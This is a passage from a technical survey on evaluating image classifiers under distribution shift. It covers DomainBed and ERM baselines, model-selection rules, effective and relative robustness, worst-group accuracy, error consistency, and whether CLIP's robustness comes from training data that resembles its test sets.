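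With the oracle, IRM comes close to the 75% that a model using only shape would reach, so some penalty weights do make it ignore colour. Training-domain validation doesn't find these weights because colour is as useful in the validation images as it was in training, so a model that ignores it scores lower. Cross-validation does badly on Colored MNIST because the dataset has only three domains, and holding out one for testing and one for validation leaves a single domain to learn from.

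IRM's small lead over ERM in the oracle average comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about 69.0% and ERM about 70.7%. A paper could report that IRM beats, loses to or ties with ERM, depending on the selection rule and the datasets.

Model selection also includes choosing which checkpoint from a training run to test. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 51 checkpoints in each of 540 training runs. Researchers can overfit a selection rule's settings to a benchmark. The study developed part of its rule on PACS and kept that part fixed for the 360 runs on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. It did not fix the rest in advance, so it describes some comparisons as exploratory.

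### What a fair comparison costs

On PACS, each algorithm needs 4 test domains × 20 choices of hyperparameters × 3 repeats, or 240 networks. This is enough for training-domain validation and for the oracle. Cross-validation also needs networks trained on only two of the four domains. With six such pairs, this adds 6 × 20 × 3 = 360 networks, if the tester reuses each one with either remaining domain as the test domain. In total, the July 2020 study trained 45,900 networks, and the ICLR version trained 58,000.

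Freezing the pretrained network and training only what follows it takes much less compute, but the scores are then not comparable with DomainBed's. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which used a frozen network, ERM averages 62.2% on PACS and only 37.6% on sketches. The paper reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own method, SaCRL, on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. When the whole network, a ResNet-18, was fine-tuned and photos were held out, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. This suggests that a method's gain over ERM can depend on keeping the network frozen, but photos are the easiest domain in PACS, so the result doesn't show whether SaCRL would keep its advantage on sketches.

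DomainBed can run all its experiments with a single command, but its code is hard to adapt. In *DomainLab*, Sun, Feistner and colleagues (2024) criticize it for tying each method to a particular network and loss function. Their package lets users combine these parts in a configuration file. In their example, which held out the sketches in PACS for testing, ERM was again competitive, and some hyperparameters made training fail altogether for other methods.

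### ERM against its rivals

In the July 2020 version, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets with training-domain validation. CORAL had the highest average, 67.2%, and group DRO the lowest, 65.5%. None of the eight other methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules.

In the ICLR version, the averages are 66.6% for ERM and 67.5% for CORAL, which is again the highest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat the claim that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection rules, but with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a difference of 1.8 points. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but with only three repeats, a real difference of a point or two can easily fail to reach significance. They recommend ERM as a safe choice, or CORAL for its high average.

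One reason ERM did so well is that earlier papers had often compared their methods with a weak version of it. On PACS, switching from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%, a bigger gain than any algorithm in DomainBed made over ERM. Representation self-challenging (RSC), which mutes the features a network relies on most, scored 87.8% on PACS in its original paper. In DomainBed, under the same conditions as ERM, it scored 85.2%, slightly below ERM.

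Many competing methods become equivalent to empirical risk minimization (ERM) at some setting, such as a penalty weight of zero. A thorough hyperparameter search can select that setting when a method's own idea doesn't help, so it is less surprising that these methods' average results are similar to ERM's.

The scores are also hard to reproduce exactly. Frikha and colleagues found that DomainBed's published code and random seeds led to different hyperparameters from those used for the published results. When they reran CORAL, its average accuracy on PACS fell from 86.2% to 84.5%, mostly because accuracy on sketches fell from 78.8% to 73.9%. The 1.7-point drop in the average is larger than CORAL's original lead over ERM.

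Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit their conclusion to the networks, datasets and hyperparameter searches they used, because experiments can't prove that a method never beats ERM.

### How the methods work

Methods for domain generalization differ in what they assume will stay the same in a new domain.

**Invariant features.** If photos, art and cartoons of a horse produce similar features inside the network, a sketch of a horse may do so too. CORAL compares the features of each pair of training domains and penalizes differences in their means and covariances:

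loss = classification loss + λ Σ_{i<j} (‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖C_i − C_j‖²)

Here μ_i is the mean feature vector of domain i, C_i is the covariance matrix of its features, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ERM. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) also match features across domains, by training a second network to identify the domain from the features and the main network to make this impossible. IRM instead requires the same final classifier to be the best one for every training domain. In Colored MNIST, this rules out relying on colour, because the relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Matching features can reduce accuracy when the domains contain different proportions of each class, because their feature distributions should then differ. Class-conditional DANN therefore matches features within each class.

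Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight to the domains on which the model does worst. At each training step, it multiplies the weight q_d of domain d by exp(ηℓ_d), where ℓ_d is the loss on that domain and η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. With DomainBed's default η of 0.01, if one domain's loss stays one unit above another's for 100 steps, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. This guards against high loss on the worst training domains, but it helps on a new domain only if that domain resembles the difficult ones.

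**Weight averaging.** The weights of a network keep moving during training, and a single checkpoint can happen to fit the training domains too closely. SWAD, a method from 2021, averages the weights over many consecutive steps of one training run, in the period when the validation loss is near its lowest:

θ_average = (θ_s + θ_{s+1} + … + θ_e) / (e − s + 1)

Here θ_t is the set of weights after step t, and s and e are the first and last steps of the period. The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Such a model should also tolerate a change in the images better. SWAD doesn't need domain labels, and a tester can combine it with most other methods.

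A pretrained network has features for many kinds of image, and fine-tuning on three domains can destroy the ones needed for an unseen fourth. Some methods therefore keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. MIRO (2022) adds a penalty when features drift from those of the pretrained model. WiSE-FT, developed for models such as CLIP, fine-tunes as usual and then averages the weights from before and after. Both methods depend on the pretrained model being good.

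Other methods add variety to the training images. COLUMBUS, proposed by Frikha and colleagues, finds the parts of an image that the network relies on most, such as an elephant's trunk, and corrupts them so that the network also has to learn from the ears and feet. Meta-learning methods simulate the test by treating some of the training domains as unseen.

### Which methods have beaten ERM since

Several later methods have scored higher than ERM in DomainBed's setting, usually by a few points. COLUMBUS averaged 78.1% on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, compared with 76.5% for ERM. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* that several kinds of methods, including weight averaging, have made significant progress on small datasets but don't generalize well to large ones such as the variants of ImageNet.

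ERM has also improved. ERM++, a version by Teterwak and colleagues, warms up the new final layer before training the rest of the network and averages the weights. According to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), such changes to initialization and training can strengthen the baseline substantially. A new method that outperforms ERM as it was trained in 2020 may therefore still do worse than ERM trained well with current techniques.

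Researchers in 2026 still use the original setting. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, uses a ResNet-50, 5,000 training steps (15,000 for DomainNet) and training-domain validation. Keeping the same setting makes results easy to compare across years, but it also tempts researchers to copy old baselines. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM's scores and standard errors at the four Terra Incognita locations match those of July 2020 to the decimal, so they are almost certainly copied. On PACS, the same paper reports 83.8% for ERM and 86.4% for SAGM, a later method. SAGM leads that ERM score by 2.6 points, but it is only 0.7 points above the 85.7% that ERM reached in July 2020.

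Papers still report oracle results, which come from models selected on the test domain. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method, with models selected this way, beats ERM on every dataset except the two MNIST variants. Such a result shows that good hyperparameters exist, but a user without labelled images from the new domain may not find them.

Pretraining on images with captions raised accuracy far more than any change of training method had. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, report that CLIP scores 82.4% on Office-Home and 56.2% on DomainNet without any training on these datasets. Both scores are about 15 points higher than those of ERM with a ResNet-50, which had reached 67.5% and 41.2% in July 2020. However, CLIP was trained on web images, so clip art and paintings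 may not be unseen domains for it.

Fine-tuning CLIP on the training domains adds a few points to average accuracy, but the gain varies by domain. On DomainNet, MIRO averaged 60.5% and WiSE-FT 60.8%. MIRO raised accuracy on quick drawings from 13.7% to 24.6%, but lowered it on photographs from 82.9% to 79.2% and on infographics from 46.4% to 43.5%. WiSE-FT lost only 1.2 points on photographs and gained about three on infographics. If the new domain consists of ordinary photographs, CLIP might work better without fine-tuning.

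### Small and artificial datasets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that most of these datasets reflect realistic situations. For somebody who wants to classify cartoons, collecting and labeling a few is easier than inventing a method that works without any. They also ask why a network that has seen only realistic pictures should be able to recognize cartoons, and point out that nobody knows the highest accuracy a method could reach. They suggest medical images from different hospitals or driving scenes from different cities as better tests.

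One defence of artificial datasets is that their makers know which features a model should use. A tester can check whether a method has stopped using colour in Colored MNIST, but can't isolate a single feature this way in camera-trap images, where background, light and animals all differ between cameras. However, success on an artificial dataset is weak evidence of success on other datasets. Galstyan (2022) notes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that most methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST, whereas the DomainBed experiments showed no such advantage on realistic ones.

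The datasets are often too small to show which of two similarly accurate methods is better. An average PACS domain has about 2,500 images, and DomainBed uses about 2,000 of them for the final test. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. Averaging over four domains reduces this to a little under one point, which is still as large as many of the differences between methods. Repeating the training doesn't remove this error, because the repeats draw on the same pool of images.

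Datasets with only four or six domains also make it impossible to compare methods on, say, the worst tenth of domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes EQRM, a method that aims to do well on difficult domains as well as on the average one. EQRM beat ERM and most of its other rivals on the DomainBed average, but the work warns that comparing only averages can mislead.

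Newer benchmarks address part of the criticism. WILDS uses data from hospitals, satellites and other real sources. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), NICO++ has 200,000 images, and its makers measured the kinds of shift in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range. The paper also introduces MMDG-Bench, a testbed for models that combine several kinds of input. The full procedure takes more computation on larger datasets, but a researcher can still train 240 networks per algorithm on PACS.

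Chen and colleagues object to this setting because nobody knows which training domains, or how many, would prepare a model for an arbitrary new one, and because labelling them is costly. Their method starts from CLIP, uses no training domains and adjusts a text prompt to each unlabelled test image. This may suit a user who can run the extra computation, but it relaxes the rule that the model learns nothing from the test domain, so its scores should be compared with those of other methods that adapt during testing.

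Testers with images from several sites can also use those instead of the standard datasets. DomainBed accepts any collection with one folder per domain and one subfolder per class, so a company with labelled images from six factories can hold out each factory in turn and measure how much accuracy varies between factories.

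## Scoring robustness apart from ordinary accuracy

One model may do better than another on shifted images because it copes better with the shift, or because it is more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first is right on 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones, and the second on 90% and 76%. The second is the better choice for use on shifted images because it gets slightly more of them right. But its accuracy falls 14 points under the shift, while the first model's falls only 5, so a researcher looking for ways to resist the shift would rather study the first.

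The size of the drop in accuracy can also mislead. On ImageNetV2, for example, more accurate models usually lose fewer points, so a small drop may only reflect high ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's accuracy under shift with the level expected from its ordinary accuracy.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy that its ordinary score predicts:

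ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

The baseline β comes from standard models, which have trained only on the ordinary training set and without any technique meant to increase robustness. To fit it, a tester does the following:

1. Measure each standard model's accuracy on both test sets, using only the classes they share.
2. Convert every accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1−p)). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
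3. Fit a straight line that predicts the shifted logit from the ordinary one.
4. Convert the line's predictions back into accuracies.

Suppose the fitted line is logit(shifted) = logit(ordinary) − 0.6. An ordinary accuracy of 80% has a logit of 1.386, so the line predicts a shifted logit of 0.786, which is a shifted accuracy of 68.7%. In the table, A and B are the two models above, and C and D are two more invented ones.

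| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 | 68.7% | +6.3 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 | 83.2% | −7.2 |
| C | 80% | 70% | 10 | 68.7% | +1.3 |
| D | 90% | 82% | 8 | 83.2% | −1.2 |

Accuracy drop and effective robustness give the same ranking for A and B but opposite rankings for C and D. D has the smaller drop, but it does slightly worse than expected, because a standard model with 90% ordinary accuracy would lose only 6.8 points. C does slightly better than expected.

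A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse. Suppose A is what became of B after somebody applied such a technique. Effective robustness rose by more than 13 points, yet the model now gets 75% of the shifted images right instead of 76%. Relative robustness measures this change directly:

τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f)

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model with the technique applied, so τ is −1 point. Taori and colleagues consider a technique useful only if both τ and effective robustness are positive, because a model can have positive effective robustness and still be inaccurate. One of their ResNet-50s, trained on artificially blurred images, had an effective robustness of +1.3 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.4 for a normally trained ResNet-50, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 31.9% instead of 76.1%.

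### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data, although these counts add up to 194, not 204. Most of the conditions are synthetic, such as image corruptions at several severities and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool the model. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

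The second column below gives the r² of the baseline, which is 1 if ordinary accuracy perfectly predicts the standard models' shifted accuracy. For the remaining models, the other two columns give the correlation between effective robustness on the natural test set and robustness to synthetic changes.

| Natural test set | Fit of the baseline (r²) | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
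|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The fit is worst on YTBB-Robust, probably because its categories don't match ImageNet's well. Robustness to corruptions barely predicts robustness on ObjectNet, but it is somewhat informative for video frames and can be more so for renditions. On ImageNet-R, the correlation was 0.76 among models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. Whether a good ImageNet-C score carries over to a natural shift depends on the shift and on the models, so a tester can't assume that it will.

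Effective and relative robustness differed most clearly for adversarially trained models. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a video test, a model gets credit only if it is right on every one of up to 20 similar frames around a chosen one. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points on this test and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame, but they were wrong more often to begin with.

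Most techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had +1.5. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which also used Google's collection of 300 million images, had +1.1, meaning it lost 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the baseline. Another network trained on the same collection had −0.23. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error at 70% accuracy is about 0.9 points, so −0.23 can't be distinguished from zero and +1.1 is only just outside the margin.

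The amount of training data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Cutting the number of classes had the same result. However, these experiments only made ImageNet smaller, and the results may not hold for larger datasets. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, but the Instagram training images may well include drawings and other renditions, in which case the test was not entirely new to those models.

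ImageNet-A's filtering produces a steep rise in accuracy just beyond ResNet-50's level. Taori and colleagues fitted two lines for this dataset, one on each side of that level.

### When shifted accuracy follows ordinary accuracy

Effective robustness makes sense only if standard models lie close to a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines well beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They used the probit instead of the logit, though the two scales give very similar results. The probit of p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

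The fit was almost perfect for several pairs of test sets. R² was 0.997 between CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and its replica CIFAR-10.2, 0.990 between CIFAR-10 and the same images with artificial fog, and 0.984 between older and newer satellite images. A larger network, different regularization, longer training or more images from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it. If the same line fits a tester's own data, the simplest way to raise accuracy on shifted data is to raise ordinary accuracy.

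Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with opposite means. The shift multiplies the means by α, multiplies the spread by γ and moves the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_ordinary)

The approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is rarely aligned with the one the classifier uses. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy should get about 81.5% on shifted data. The line should fail when the model's assumptions don't hold. For instance, if pretraining data contain information about the shift, the classifier is no longer independent of the shift's direction and may lie above the line.

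Another condition is that the shift doesn't change the shape of the clouds. Adding independent Gaussian noise to each pixel changes it, and R² on CIFAR-10 with such noise was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This supports the explanation in the case of noise. But real photographs don't form round clouds, and nobody can yet tell from a shift alone whether a line will appear.

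Pretraining had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam's camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks formed a separate line, perhaps because ImageNet has more varied viewpoints than the camera traps. ImageNet classifiers applied zero-shot to CIFAR-10 were above the usual line, and two CLIP models were slightly above it.

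The clearest exception was Camelyon17, in which models judge whether a small image of breast tissue contains a tumour and are tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Ordinary accuracy barely predicts shifted accuracy there, so effective robustness has no meaningful baseline.

### When ordinary accuracy misleads

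On Camelyon17, higher ordinary accuracy can even go with lower accuracy at a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs with ten new seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. Because the differences in ordinary accuracy were small, they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range of ordinary accuracy and showed the downward trend clearly, often after an initial rise.

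Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found four patterns in plots of accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues add this one as a fifth.

| Pattern across models | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and better ordinary accuracy brings better shifted accuracy. |
| Vertical line | Several features work equally well on ordinary images, but not on shifted ones. |
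| No clear trend | The cause is the same, but the task is harder, so ordinary accuracy varies too. |
| Low horizontal line | The shift is so severe that no model copes. |
| Falling line | Some features help on ordinary images and mislead on shifted ones. |

When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten epochs, the falling line disappeared and they got a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. To find out which pattern applies, a tester therefore needs to save checkpoints throughout training and plot each run separately.

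They found some inverse trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the kind of bird. The epoch with the best ordinary accuracy was often not the one with the best shifted accuracy. This is a problem for training-domain validation, which discards any model that is more robust but has lower ordinary accuracy. Selecting models this way also makes it impossible to check whether the two accuracies rise together.

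It is unknown how often ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift trade off. The clearest evidence comes from linear classifiers on fixed features, which few people would deploy. The trade-off can be avoided on Camelyon17, where methods that build in more knowledge of the task beat both the best ordinary accuracy and the best shifted accuracy in these experiments.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label, added label noise with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks in various configurations. Among networks that had memorized every noisy label, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The two accuracies rose together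 among networks trained on clean labels and, less closely, among networks that had not fully memorized the noise.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the right answer but happen to single out that image. This may do little harm until a shift moves many of those features at once. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for linear classifiers. If the classifier puts an example in the positive class, the probability that the shift moves it to the other class is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

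Γ = k(τg − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, g is how strongly the shift pushes against those weights on average, C is the highest score of any example, and σ describes how much the shift varies. The bound holds only when C is at most kτg. With τ = M = σ = 1, g = 0.5 and C = 2, the bound is 80% for 20 nuisance features and 98% for 40.

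More data doesn't necessarily help, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under distribution shift. However, a noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and on Colored MNIST the two accuracies rose together when there was little noise. The result matters most to testers who get their labels from an unreliable automatic source and train their networks to zero training error.

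### Comparing models with different training data

The baseline assumes that one test set is in-distribution for every model, which isn't true when one model learned from ImageNet and another from captioned web images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned images from YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was measured on held-out YFCC images.

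Both results have the same cause. A model scores lower on an ordinary test set that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a lower shifted accuracy, which the model then easily exceeds. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, x and y, one for each training set:

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b

The weights w_x and w_y and the constant b are fitted using models trained on either dataset or on mixtures of the two. Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus β.

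In a test of 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the average error in predicting accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 2.22 to 0.95 points. The ImageNet models' apparent effective robustness fell from +3.9 to +0.6 points, so most of it had come from the choice of ordinary test set. Shi and colleagues report that the gains of zero-shot CLIP-like models also shrink under this measure.

The repair takes a lot of compute because it requires many models trained on subsets and mixtures of both datasets. It also requires a labelled sample of each model's training data. Shi and colleagues labelled theirs by matching captions with class names, which isn't possible when a model's developer keeps the data private. The repair also assumes that the two training sets are much more like each other than like the shifted test set. Researchers who can't meet these conditions can still report raw accuracy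 on both test sets, but they shouldn't describe a zero-shot model's distance from ImageNet's line as robustness.

A simpler score does not require fitting a line. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, call a classifier robust if its ImageNet accuracy is at least 75% and it keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Model A from the first table passes because it keeps 94% of its accuracy (75/80), while B fails because it keeps 84%. Of the models they compared, only BASIC, ALIGN and a large CLIP model passed on natural shifts, and all three were trained on images with captions. None passed on artificial shifts, where the CLIP model kept only 68%. The score treats ImageNet as the ordinary test set even for models that never trained on it, so it has the problem that Shi and colleagues describe.

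### Accuracy on the worst group

All the scores so far are averages over a test set. Worst-group accuracy, the usual score for subpopulation shift, is the lowest accuracy on any group:

acc_worst(f) = min_d acc_d(f)

Suppose 90% of the test images come from region 1 and 10% from region 2. One model scores 90% on region 1 and 50% on region 2, and another scores 86% and 80%. The first has the better average, 86.0% against 85.4%, but its worst-group accuracy is 30 points lower. The second is the safer choice if people in both regions will depend on it.

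Worst-group accuracy may also follow ordinary accuracy. The R² of 0.984 comes from Miller and colleagues' scores for 162 models on the worst region in the newer satellite images. The relation is not always so regular. Teney and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues in which accuracy on two subgroups rises together among some models, but among others it falls on one as it rises on the other.

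Worst-group accuracy, the minimum across groups, is sensitive to small groups. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points. If a model had a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten such groups, its lowest measured score would still average about 74%, because at least one group nearly always scores low by chance. More groups lower the expected minimum further, so worst-group scores are comparable only when the groups and their sizes are the same. It helps to report every group's accuracy and number of images next to the minimum.

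The worst group may also simply be the hardest. Any model will score low on blurred night photographs, for example. Testing several standard models on the same groups shows how much of a gap is particular to one model.

### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two models can have the same accuracy on shifted images and fail on different ones. Error consistency measures whether two observers, such as a model and a person, tend to be right and wrong on the same images. Accurate observers agree often by chance alone, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

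κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), with c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two observers who are right 90% and 80% of the time would agree on 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%, of the images by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23.

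A kappa of 1 is possible only when the two accuracies are equal. In this example, the observers can agree on at most 90% of the images, which limits kappa to 0.62. A model that is much more or much less accurate than people will therefore have a low kappa even if its errors overlap with theirs as much as possible. Testers should report accuracy alongside kappa.

The Model-vs-Human suite, which Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021, compares models with people on the same altered images. People's error consistency with each other, measured by kappa, is only about 0.39, which serves as the ceiling for models. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether models become more like people when they learn what images look like as well as how to label them. They trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data,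 varying only the relative weight of the two goals. Error consistency on altered images was highest for a mixture of the two, though still lower than for the large image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

Those generators also learned from far more data, and with text, so their lead doesn't show that generating images leads a model to make errors like a person's. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite evidence that removing fine detail from a classifier's input reproduces part of the generators' advantage.

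High error consistency isn't always desirable. In the example with a kappa of 0.23, both observers are wrong on 5% of the images, compared with 2% if their errors were independent. If one observer is a model and the other is the person checking its work, the person will miss more of the model's mistakes.

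## Checking that the test images are new to the model

A test set measures performance under distribution shift only if the model's training data contains few or no images of the same kind. That was a safe assumption for ImageNet classifiers tested on sketches. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen sketches, clip art and blurred pictures during training, so a high score on such images may only show that the model was trained on similar ones.

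Pretraining contamination occurs when a model's pretraining data includes images from the domain that is meant to be new to it. This is a problem when the score is used to estimate accuracy on other unfamiliar images, such as scans from a new type of microscope, which are rare on the web. It doesn't matter to a user who wants to sort clip art and just needs the model with the highest accuracy on clip art.

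### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 and reported that it was exceptionally accurate on shifted images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the smaller versions, ViT-B/32, zero-shot scores of 63.4% on ImageNet, 69.2% on ImageNet-R and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. ResNet-50 does better on ImageNet but reaches only 36% on ImageNet-R.

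In 2022, Fang and colleagues found that the training data accounted for CLIP's robustness, while the captions, the loss function and the number of images mattered little. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness even when their training methods differed. This left open which property of the data was responsible. Varied photographs might teach a model features that also work for drawings, or the data might include many drawings.

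### Removing the training images closest to the test

Mayilvahanan and Wiedemer's team tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contains close matches to the test images. OpenAI's training data is private, so they trained their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million web images with captions. They first removed duplicates and very similar images within the collection, which left 200 million images and hardly changed accuracy.

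One study measured the similarity of a test image and a training image as the cosine similarity of their vectors from an existing CLIP image encoder. By this measure, 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, and 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose with similarity. The model was right on 35% of sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and on up to 69% of sketches with a duplicate in the training data. Part of that difference may be due to how hard the sketches are to recognize, because a typical drawing of a banana is both common on the web and easy to recognize.

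To measure the effect directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION image that was closer to a test image than any ImageNet training image was. A training image x had to go if, for some test image t,

s(t,x) > max_z s(t,z), where z runs over ImageNet's training images

They also added ImageNet's training images, with captions such as "a photo of a dog". After the removal, the training image most similar to each test image was therefore as similar to it as the closest image in ImageNet's training set. They repeated the removal and the training separately for each test set.

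| Test set | LAION images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

The CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 5.4 points, but it was still about 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of the CLIP model's advantage.

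However, the rule removed individual images, not a whole style. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the rule removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats and cars in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured accuracy on an entirely new style. They leave open whether a model can learn what a sketch looks like from sketches of cats, learn what a dog looks like from photographs, and combine the two.

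### Training on photographs alone

A year later, part of the same group removed the style itself. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish copies of test images in the training data from domain contamination, which includes any training image in the style of the test. They divided images into three groups, mainly by texture:

- Natural images keep fine texture. Most are photographs, including grainy ones and ones with a watermark.
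- Renditions have flat or simplified texture, as in sketches, paintings and clip art.
- Ambiguous images mix the two or fit neither, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm.

One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these and used the rest for validation and testing. They accepted only images classified above a confidence threshold, which they set so that 98% of the accepted validation images were correct. This threshold excluded more than half of the suitable images, but the 200 million images still yielded two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

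The test sets also needed cleaning. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, 859 were clearly renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. In DomainNet's supposedly photographic domain, 111 of 1,000 images were renditions. After filtering, 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images remained.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of equal size. The accuracies below are averages over five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, taken from ImageNet's variants and DomainNet.

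| Training data, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
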